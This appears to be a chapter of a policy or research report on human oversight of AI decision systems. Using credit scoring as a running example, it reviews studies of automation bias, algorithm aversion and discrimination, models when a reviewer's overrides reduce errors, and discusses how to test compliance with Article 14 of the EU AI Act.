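Suppose the bank's officers refused too many people from one district for years, and the bank trained its model on those decisions. The model now scores residents of that district lower than their payment histories justify. An officer with no opinion about the district confirms the refusals because he trusts the system, so its bias enters his decisions.

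Automation bias can explain his behaviour, but so can a feeling that the decision is someone else's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that decision-makers did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm and compared this to obedience, in which people shift responsibility for an act to the authority that directs it. Bias can also pass from chatbots and similar systems to the people who use them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which language models' biased recommendations altered people's hiring decisions.

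The reviewer can also add a bias that the system does not have. Suppose a fair model recommends loans for Mr Weber and Mr Rossi, whose incomes, debts and payment histories match. The officer thinks Italians are careless with money, so he grants Weber's loan but overrides the recommendation for Rossi. People discriminate in this way without AI too. A study that Kaya and Bogers cite found that, on one recruitment platform, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens.

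In selective adherence, the reviewer follows the AI when its recommendation matches his prior beliefs or stereotypes and overrides it when it does not. For example, a loan officer who believes that young self-employed men are bad risks might take a recommendation to refuse one as confirmation and sign within a minute. If the system recommends granting the loan, he might search the bank statements until he finds a late payment, then refuse. His written reason is true, so an auditor would see the problem only by checking how he treats late payments by customers he likes.

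The bank would have to respond differently in each case. Retraining the model would help the people in the underrated district but not Mr Rossi, because the model's recommendation for him was already right. A better model would help the self-employed man only if the officer were willing to trust it.

### Discounting the algorithm

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its reliability warrants, often after seeing it err. Researchers also use the term for a greater readiness to take advice from a person than from a machine. An officer who ignores the model and his colleagues alike would be averse in the first sense, which is the one used here, but not in the second. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people may discount algorithms because they want to keep a sense of agency or because they don't understand the logic behind the advice.

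*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments on "algorithm appreciation", in which laypeople relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The effect appeared when 202 people made estimates about an image, 215 forecast the popularity of songs, and 286 forecast romantic matches. The experimenters also gave the romantic-match materials to 119 researchers who specialise in judgment and decision-making, and these researchers predicted the wrong result.

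In a later experiment in the same series, 70 national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did. But the professionals heavily discounted any advice, which suggests that they trusted their own judgment more than that they disliked algorithms. Among the laypeople who judged images, those who did better on a maths test relied more on the algorithm.

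Aversion to using a model is not in itself prejudice. An officer who ignores a good model and judges every file himself will make more mistakes, but they need not fall on any one group. The outcome becomes discriminatory if his own judgment is biased against a group.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this on lending and hiring professionals. The long 2025 report and a peer-reviewed paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which had three steps.

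In February 2023 the team recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, to act as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work, and got 61 sums right on average. As a stand-in for borrowing, they imagined receiving 100 points from a banker, turning them into 300, and deciding how many to give back. They could keep them all, but returned 108 on average. They also reported their age, gender, nationality, education and income, and answered questions about motivation and self-confidence, which the team converted into an "interview score".

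The team then trained AI models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30% on each task. The "generic" models used all six characteristics, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The team chose to omit these two after first trying to remove both biases by reweighting the training data, which could not protect both characteristics satisfactorily at once.

| Task | Accuracy of the generic model | Accuracy of the fair model |
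|---|---|---|
| Lending | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Hiring | 91.3% | 84.5% |

For comparison, a model that output "no" for everyone would be right about 70% of the time. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, in the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries, half in banking and half in human resources, each saw 12 pairs of the applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. To give them a reason to choose well, the team paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The selected applicants also received real money.

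Participants with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The team also told them which kind of AI they had. Those with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI read that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate on protected characteristics.

### What the bankers and recruiters did

This warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Those who had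 an AI earned no more than those without one.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this bias, and the generic AI reversed it. Most people who ask for a fair hiring tool probably don't expect it to correct a bias against men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. Participants without AI already favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias.

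Participants had said beforehand how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They ranked interview score, income and education highest and gender lowest. Still, 51% preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, and each nationality tended to prefer its own. These stated preferences predicted their choices whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Both the system's bias and the reviewers' own therefore affected the final decisions.

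### Can a fair AI sharpen a reviewer's prejudice?

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a less obvious danger, which the economist Khan had described in 2023. Accurate advice can hurt people a reviewer is prejudiced against, because it removes errors that might have worked in their favor. Suppose a credit officer can make only one loan and must choose between a woman whose creditworthiness is 7 and a man whose creditworthiness is 6. The officer prefers to lend to men and will choose a woman only if she is at least 2 points ahead. If an accurate and unbiased AI gives the officer the true figures, the man gets the loan. Without the AI, the officer has to guess, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5, in which case she gets the loan.

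But errors can also hurt her. Suppose the officer's guess about the gap between them is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 points. A woman 1 point ahead then gets the loan 31% of the time without the AI and never with it. A woman 3 points ahead gets it 69% of the time without the AI and always with it. Accurate advice helps women who clear the officer's private hurdle and hurts the rest, so its overall effect depends on how many women are in each group.

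In the experiment, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. The team takes this as reassurance that a fair AI did not enable more precise discrimination. That is true of these participants, but it is a weak test of Khan's argument because they made so little use of the AI's advice, and advice they ignored could not help them discriminate more precisely. The risk would be greater at a bank whose officers read the scores closely.

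### The company's interests

After the experiment, the team interviewed 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and those of society. They saw their job as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

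The generic models, which used gender and nationality, were more accurate than the fair ones. If a bank's model had the same advantage, an officer who only wanted the bank to be repaid would have a reason to follow it, even if he thought for himself and had nothing against women or Italians. He would then be passing on the model's bias for a reason that has little to do with automation bias. EU law prohibits such discrimination whether or not it is profitable. The officer may not know that he is taking part in it, or may assume that someone above him has checked.

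The volunteers were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least happy to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They believed they were better than the AI at weighing individual cases. They may be right, although judgments of soft qualities are also the most open to a reviewer's liking for people similar to himself. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct. The group of thirteen illustrates such motives but is too small to show how common they are.

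### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used working professionals, real applicants and real models, whereas many studies use students and invented advice. But the stakes were small, with bankers earning €4.40 on average and recruiters €6.00. The borrowing task also does not closely resemble a real loan. Repayment was voluntary, so it showed generosity, while a bank mostly wants to know whether a customer bound by a contract will be able to pay.

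The accuracy figures are probably too high. Gaudeul and colleagues did not reserve a separate group of applicants for a final test, and they acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well the models generalise. The professionals also chose among applicants from the pool used to train the models. If this inflated the models' accuracy, it also inflated the earnings from following them, and the participants' reluctance to do so was more reasonable than it appears.

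"Fair" also has a narrow meaning here, since a model that cannot see gender may still pick up traces of it in other data, such as income. Participants had just stated their preferences about gender and nationality and seen them set out in a table, which could have made them more conscious of these characteristics, or more careful about them, than they would be at work. About half of the 2,852 professionals who entered the survey remained after comprehension questions, dropouts and limits on completion time, and they may have been more attentive than the average reviewer.

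### Selective adherence is harder to prove than it looks

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. The same pattern can appear when a reviewer ignores the AI entirely, so it is not necessarily selective adherence. Three hypothetical officers each choose the German applicant in 60% of pairs when they work alone, and differ only in how they react to advice.

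| Officer | Agrees when the AI recommends the German | Agrees when the AI recommends the Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 60% | 40% |
| Moves 10 points toward any advice | 70% | 50% |
| Moves 20 points, but only toward advice he likes | 80% | 40% |

All three agree with the AI more often when it recommends the German, but only the third adheres selectively. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would have decided without the AI's advice.

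The experiment included people who decided without AI, and their choices count against selective adherence. If people had followed the advice mainly when it suited them, their stated preferences should have predicted their choices more strongly with AI than without it. Instead, preferences predicted choices about equally well in both cases. Participants' prejudices clearly still affected their decisions when they had advice, but there is little sign that they used the advice selectively to support those prejudices.

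Most of the wider evidence for selective adherence comes from public administration. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc for the view that decision-makers give more weight to AI outputs that confirm their biases and contest or discount those that contradict their preconceptions. They also cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers followed AI advice depending on whether it matched their professional intuition.

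The police study needs careful reading, because it can be sensible to trust advice more when it matches one's own judgment. If an officer has read a file, found two unexplained debts and leaned toward refusal, a recommendation to refuse is a second opinion that entitles him to be more confident. But if his first opinion is a stereotype, the system's agreement does not justify it. A researcher who sees only that reviewers follow advice they agree with can't tell these cases apart. Varying the applicant's group while keeping the rest of the file the same helps to separate them.

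Some reviewers do resist a biased system. In a study by Jussupow and colleagues, which the same report cites, evaluators relied less on a gender-biased AI only if they were aware of gender stereotypes in society. A loan officer who doesn't know that lenders have treated a group unfairly will find it hard to notice when a model does the same.

### The same mistake with a different label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates one part of a reviewer's attitude, beliefs about who made the recommendation. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's work that had already received 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the proper grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the proper grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.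 The experimenters told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and half that an algorithm had.

They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the proper one:

| Existing grade | Average distance if a colleague gave it | Average distance if an algorithm gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

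When the grade was three points too harsh, teachers left about half of the error in place regardless of who had supposedly made it, but they left more when they believed it came from an algorithm. After controlling for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. They found no significant difference for the lenient grade. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a separate test showed that the effect of the algorithm label differed between the two cases.

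The difference in behaviour is much better established than its explanation. Strictness may make an algorithm seem competent. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability and responsibility, but they asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had chosen a grade. Teachers also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

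These teachers were wary of automated grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average rating was −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade students and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. Many worried that it would miss a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. A reviewer's stated opinion of AI in general may be a poor predictor of how he treats a particular recommendation.

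Each teacher graded one exercise, for a charity donation of 50 cents, so it is unclear how far the result applies to daily work. If credit officers behaved the same way, they would be more likely to uphold a wrongful refusal from the system than one from a colleague, but no more likely to uphold a wrongful approval. This would hurt any group that the system underrates, even if the officers had no prejudice against it.

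### Recruiters who reduced a gender gap

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, human reviewers seem to have made things fairer. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 they have first seen a list of 100 candidates that an algorithm recommends, which they may use or skip. Kaya and Bogers, the former a Jobindex employee, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Their main measure compares women's chance of selection with men's:

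ratio = (share of women in the database selected) ÷ (share of men in the database selected)

At 1, women and men are equally likely to be selected. Below 1, women are less likely.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone, taking the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from the list | 0.79 |
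| The same recruiters, candidates they then found by searching | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, and that looking at the recommendations improved the searches that followed. The first conclusion matches the figures, but the second is doubtful because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in.

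This ratio depends heavily on the industry, because it counts everyone with an available CV, not just people qualified for the job. A vacancy for an electrician will lower the ratio even if the recruiter treats all qualified electricians alike, since most of them are men. If recruiters tended to skip the list for such jobs, the human-only figure would look worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the algorithm's top candidates and 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the list. So recruiters narrowed the gap when they chose from the list, but did not close it.

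The recruiters did so without seeing anyone's gender, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. They suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse list, though it is hard to see how they could do this deliberately with only the clues in a CV. They also suggest that the algorithm learned from a time when recruiters still saw names and photos. In that case, its recommendations would have carried the prejudices of earlier recruiters, and later recruiters, who saw less, would have partly undone them.

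The candidates recruiters contacted were more evenly balanced than those whose details they only clicked on. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny made the selection fairer. This is plausible, but the candidates who received that scrutiny also differed from the rest. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness.

### Why the results conflict

The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment brought their own preferences into the decision, while the Jobindex recruiters reduced a bias. The difference is probably due partly to the information each group could see. Every file in the experiment showed the applicant's gender and nationality, so a participant who preferred Germans could act on that preference. A Jobindex recruiter who preferred men had much less information about applicants' gender.

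The tasks also differed. The experiment forced a choice between two people, so favouring one meant rejecting the other, whereas a Jobindex recruiter typically contacts 15 to 25 people and can add candidates the algorithm missed. This wider choice still does not guarantee a fair result. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which researchers gave people gender-balanced lists to choose from. This reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

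The two studies also use different measures, so they could reach different conclusions about the same office. The Joint Research Centre estimated how much gender affected a choice between people with the same education, age, income and interview score. The Jobindex ratio compares all women with all men. A recruiter could improve the ratio while still passing over a better-qualified woman in some cases, or leave it low while treating equally qualified people the same.

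Different comparisons also explain why professionals can appear averse to algorithms in one study and deferential in another. The Joint Research Centre compared participants' choices with the AI's grades and found that participants followed the grades only a little more than half the time. The Greek experiment compared responses to an algorithm's grade with responses to the same grade from a colleague. A reviewer can discount advice in general and still discount a harsh grade less when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a colleague.

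Expertise explains less. The forecasters discounted advice heavily, but the Greek teachers were also professionals and left much of an obvious error uncorrected. The bankers were not experts at their assigned task, because banking doesn't teach people to predict how much money a stranger will return in a game. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgment may matter more, whether or not it is justified.

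The comparison with Jobindex suggests hiding names, nationality and gender from the bank's credit officer. This would make it harder for him to act on a prejudice against Mr Rossi, but also harder to notice that the system keeps refusing people like Mr Rossi, so someone else at the bank would have to check for that.

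## When a reviewer improves decisions, and how to measure it

A credit officer can correct the system's mistakes, but he can also overrule it when it is right. His review improves the bank's decisions only if the corrections outweigh the mistakes he introduces. That depends on how well he chooses his overrides and how often the system errs.

### The override condition

Suppose the officer can only grant or refuse, every recommendation is either right or wrong, and both kinds of wrong decision cost the same. Three rates then determine whether he helps:

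- e, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- h, the share of wrong recommendations that he overrides;
- f, the share of right recommendations that he overrides.

With only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives a right decision, and overriding a right one always gives a wrong decision. The error rate is e without him. With him it is

e − h·e + f·(1 − e).

He therefore reduces errors only if

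h·e > f·(1 − e).

The table applies this to 1,000 loan applications.

| Rates | System's errors | Errors he corrects | Errors he adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 10%, h = 40%, f = 2% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| e = 10%, h = 40%, f = 5% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| e = 2%, h = 40%, f = 2% | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |

The officers in the first two rows catch the same number of errors, but the second does harm because he also rejects 5% of the 900 right recommendations. The officer in the third row is as good as the one in the first, but he works with a better system, so he has fewer errors to catch and more right recommendations he could wrongly reject. With h at 40% and f at 2%, he helps only if the system is wrong on more than about 4.8% of files.

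The condition holds exactly when more than half of the officer's overrides are right. In the first row 40 out of 58 are right, in the second 40 out of 85, and in the third 8 out of about 28. A bank that can establish the right answer for a random sample of overridden files can therefore check whether review helps without knowing e, h or f. If an officer's overrides have nothing to do with whether the system is wrong, h equals f, and he helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

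The third row illustrates a risk but is not a forecast, because h and f would probably change with the system. A better model may leave only errors that are hard to spot, which lowers h. An officer who comes to trust the model will override it less, which lowers f as well. Ben never overrides, so his h and f are both zero and he doesn't change any decisions.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

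A bad loan and a wrongful refusal rarely cost the same. Suppose the system recommends approving 700 of the 1,000 loans, and 60 of those customers would default. It recommends refusing the other 300 applicants, 40 of whom would have repaid. A cautious officer confirms every refusal and checks only the approvals. He stops 24 of the 60 bad loans (40%) but also refuses 32 of the 640 good customers (5%), so total errors rise from 100 to 108.

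If a bad loan costs the bank €5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it €1,000 in lost profit, the reviewer saves the bank €120,000 and loses it €32,000, a net gain of €88,000. But if each wrongful refusal also costs the customer €3,000, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, the refusals cost €128,000 in total and his review does more harm than good.

For recommendations to grant, the condition becomes

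h·e·(cost of a bad loan) > f·(1 − e)·(cost of a wrongful refusal),

with all three rates measured on those recommendations alone. For recommendations to refuse, the two costs change places. Two careful evaluators could thus disagree about the same officer because they count different people's losses. An evaluation that counted only the bank's money would miss much of what Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to protect.

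### Sensitivity and threshold

An officer who becomes more suspicious will usually catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse judgments made on noisy evidence. It separates how suspicious the officer is from how well he can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often mix the two together.

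Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to reviewers. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence, and can be pictured as a threshold. The officer has some degree of doubt about the recommendation in each file, and he overrides it when his doubt passes the threshold. His doubt is stronger on average when the system is wrong, but he sometimes doubts a sound recommendation or sees nothing odd in a wrong one.

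In the simplest version, his doubts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on what people perceive without noticing it, gives as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the credit officer, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The officer in the first row of the earlier table has a d′ of 1.80, and the officer in the second row has a d′ of 1.39. Both catch the same number of errors, but the second is worse at telling errors from sound recommendations.

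The next table keeps d′ at 1.80 and moves only the threshold.

| Threshold for overriding | h | f | Errors after review if the system makes 100 | Errors after review if it makes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 120 | 104 |
| Medium | 40% | 2% | 78 | 32 |
| High | 10% | 0.1% | 91 | 19 |

The suspicious officer in the top row catches 70% of the system's errors but still makes the bank's decisions worse. The medium threshold is close to the best possible when the system makes 100 errors. When it makes 20, the high threshold is close to the best, and review then removes only one error per thousand files. If the bank installs a better model, the officer should override it much less often, and even if he adjusts perfectly, he can contribute little unless his sensitivity improves.

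*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models sensitivity as growing with the square root of the evidence's precision. That precision is the sum of baseline evidence, human skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps, and whatever an automated checker adds. Doubling sensitivity therefore takes four times the precision. The model fixes the false-alarm rate, because a checker who could reject freely would catch every error by rejecting everything. Telling officers to be more critical may only lower their threshold for rejecting, whereas giving them the letter that confirms a repaid debt, and time to read it, adds evidence.

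Langer and colleagues point out that when the theory is applied to unfair outputs, someone has to choose a standard of unfairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. One auditor might call the loan model unfair if it refuses a larger share of applicants from one district. Another might object only if it treats applicants with identical payment histories differently. An officer who overrides the model to even out refusal rates would score well by the first auditor's standard and badly by the second's.

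### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires two numbers, the share of right recommendations accepted (1 − f) and the share of wrong ones overridden (h). An officer can get a perfect score on the first by accepting everything, and on the second by rejecting everything.

These numbers measure the final decisions but not how the advice affected them. To measure that effect, the bank needs to know what the officer would have decided alone. Suppose Anna judges 200 files with known answers, then sees the system's recommendations and may revise. Initially, she and the system agree on 160 files, and both are wrong on 5 of those. They disagree on the other 40, of which the system is right on 25 and she is right on 15.

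She switches to the system's answer on 20 of the 25 files where only the system is right, and keeps her own on 6 of the 15 where only she is right. Alone she would have made 30 errors, and the system alone would have made 20. Together they make 19, which is 11 fewer than she would have made alone but only one fewer than the system would have. A bank that compared this result only with her unaided work would call the arrangement a success. It would be right that the tool helps her, but it would learn almost nothing about whether her review protects customers from the tool's errors.

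Like the weight of advice, this measure requires Anna to give her own answer before she sees the recommendation. If she normally sees the recommendation first, the test measures a different process from the one the bank uses.

### Why agreement rates prove little

Organisations like to report how often reviewers agree with a system, because they can count agreement without knowing the right answers. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner will attack her again. Officers reportedly keep its rating in about 95% of cases, which looks like rubber-stamping.

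But the same agreement rate can come from good or bad review. Suppose each of 1,000 ratings is simply right or wrong, and the system gets 100 wrong. At 95% agreement, the officers override 50 ratings. That leaves 50 errors if every override corrects one, and 150 if every override replaces a right rating. The credit officer who cut errors from 100 to 78 agreed with the system on 94% of files, while the one who raised them to 105 agreed on 91.5%. Rewarding officers for overriding more would have favoured the one who added errors.

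An agreement rate limits what review can achieve. Officers who override 5% of ratings can't correct more than 5% of them, so if independent tests showed that a system was wrong 15% of the time, at least 10% of the final ratings would still be wrong. Frequent overrides could also help a bank's legal position under the SCHUFA judgment, even if they make its decisions worse.

### The refused loan

To learn whether an override was right, the bank has to know whether the customer would have repaid the loan. It will eventually find out if the officer approves a loan despite a recommendation to refuse it, but it will never find out if he refuses a loan that was recommended.

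The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in bail decisions. When a judge imposes cash bail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it.

The missing outcomes make harsh reviewers look better than they are. In the example of the cautious officer, the bank would see defaults fall from 60 to 36, but its loss figures would not include the 32 good customers he turned away. The bank also cannot assume that refused customers would have repaid like those who got loans, because his reasons for refusing them may be related to how likely they were to repay.

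Ben-Michael and colleagues get around part of the problem by randomising whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 2,000 applications to two equal groups. Officers who see the score grant 700 loans, of which 650 are repaid. Officers who don't see it grant 690, of which 630 are repaid. The group with the score therefore has 10 fewer defaults and 20 more repaid loans. Because randomisation makes the two groups alike, each should contain about the same number of customers who would repay, so officers who saw the score must have wrongly refused about 20 fewer of them. In total, the score reduces errors by about 30, although nobody knows how many wrongful refusals either group contained.

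This works only if showing the officer the score affects repayment solely through the officer's decision. It would fail if officers told customers their scores and customers changed their behaviour as a result.

The experiment also shows only whether the score improves the officer's decisions, whereas oversight law relies on the officer to improve the system's. To measure the officer's effect directly, the bank would have to let the system decide some applications alone, which may be illegal. Without such a group, Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only upper and lower limits for the difference. At a bank, the uncertainty would come from applicants whom the system would have approved but the officer refused.

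### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history, contributed to a recommendation for one or the other. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings.

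The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did, so the judge still departed from it about a quarter of the time. When the two disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong, and a further analysis found no evidence that it helped the judge choose the right recommendations to reject.

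*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, also found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. It found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women, whatever their risk, and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

The results look better for the judge as a reviewer. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with or without the recommendation, although seeing the recommendation did not improve the judge's own decisions on this kind of error. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

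Which arrangement is preferable depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrongful release. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the data favoured the judge alone over the PSA alone if unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad. For new violent crime, the threshold was a ratio of 0.35. Below these thresholds the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

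### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

A technical fault let researchers see how trained staff handle wrong scores at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to refer for investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the system marks the call as a mandatory referral, which staff can drop only with a supervisor's approval.

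After launch, the county discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often entering zeros where there should have been a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Staff referred 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that the recalculated score would not have marked. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigations led to services for more than half of the underestimated cases in that band, compared with 15% of the others. Staff seem to have recognised need that the displayed score understated. For scores that were too high, a clear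 difference appeared only in the highest band.

These results show that staff were somewhat sensitive to errors, but not that their overrides reduced errors overall. Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory marks and 43% of the mistaken ones. Overrides bring decisions closer to the recalculated scores only if more than half of them are right, which here would require at least about 40% of the marks to have been mistaken. Judging staff by closeness to those scores would be a harsh test, though, because the scores are only predictions. Staff also had the content of the call, and the county did not expect them to follow the score every time.

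De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the staff did well. The staff could still look up the underlying records, which were often correct where the model's inputs were wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired after the tool was introduced might do worse. The comparison is retrospective, so it can't separate these explanations. A credit officer who can see a payslip might similarly notice that the system has misread an income, but it is less clear that he would notice a model giving the right income too much weight.

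### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each expressed as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the credit officer does.

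The average conceals opposite results. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because the AI had the same accuracy in two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
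| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate, e in the override condition, was 27% in both tasks. Human involvement added 4 errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed 17 per 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, loan officers are least likely to improve on a model's decisions when their bank bought the model because it outperforms them.

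The averages don't show what would happen at a particular bank, because results varied enormously between experiments. Using the better of two measured performances as the standard also sets it slightly too high, because the higher score may be partly due to luck. The experiments measured only task performance, not other reasons for involving a person, such as giving customers someone who can hear their case.

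Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Most of this research therefore can't show whether the person added anything to the AI.

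The new analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about conventional credit scoring. The automated reading may also have introduced mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory, and the studies differed in other ways too.

The EDPS's 2025 briefing calls the belief that human-machine combinations are inherently superior misleading. Both analyses support that criticism, but they don't support the claim that people always make a system worse. In the examples of the bird images, the Wisconsin judge and the Allegheny staff, people had relevant knowledge or evidence and improved on the machine in at least some respect.

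### Testing compliance with Article 14

Article 14 does not specify how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. An auditor could work through a checklist, or researchers could measure whether reviewers detect and correct errors.

A checklist turns the article's wording into questions, such as whether anyone has made the officer aware that he may trust the system too much, whether he has had adequate training in its limits, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer these at low cost and in the same way at every bank. The answers can expose serious failures, such as an override that the back office ignores. An experiment with practice files might miss that failure.

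But Ben, who confirms refusals without opening the file, could pass every item, and so could the officer who raises errors from 100 to 105. A longer list might not help, because items could be added without end, from required skills to maximum shift lengths. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it after the fact.

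An empirical test would track which errors officers catch and which correct recommendations they reject as they review files over a set period. This comes closer to the EDPS's definition of effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, but it costs much more and needs people who know how to run such studies.

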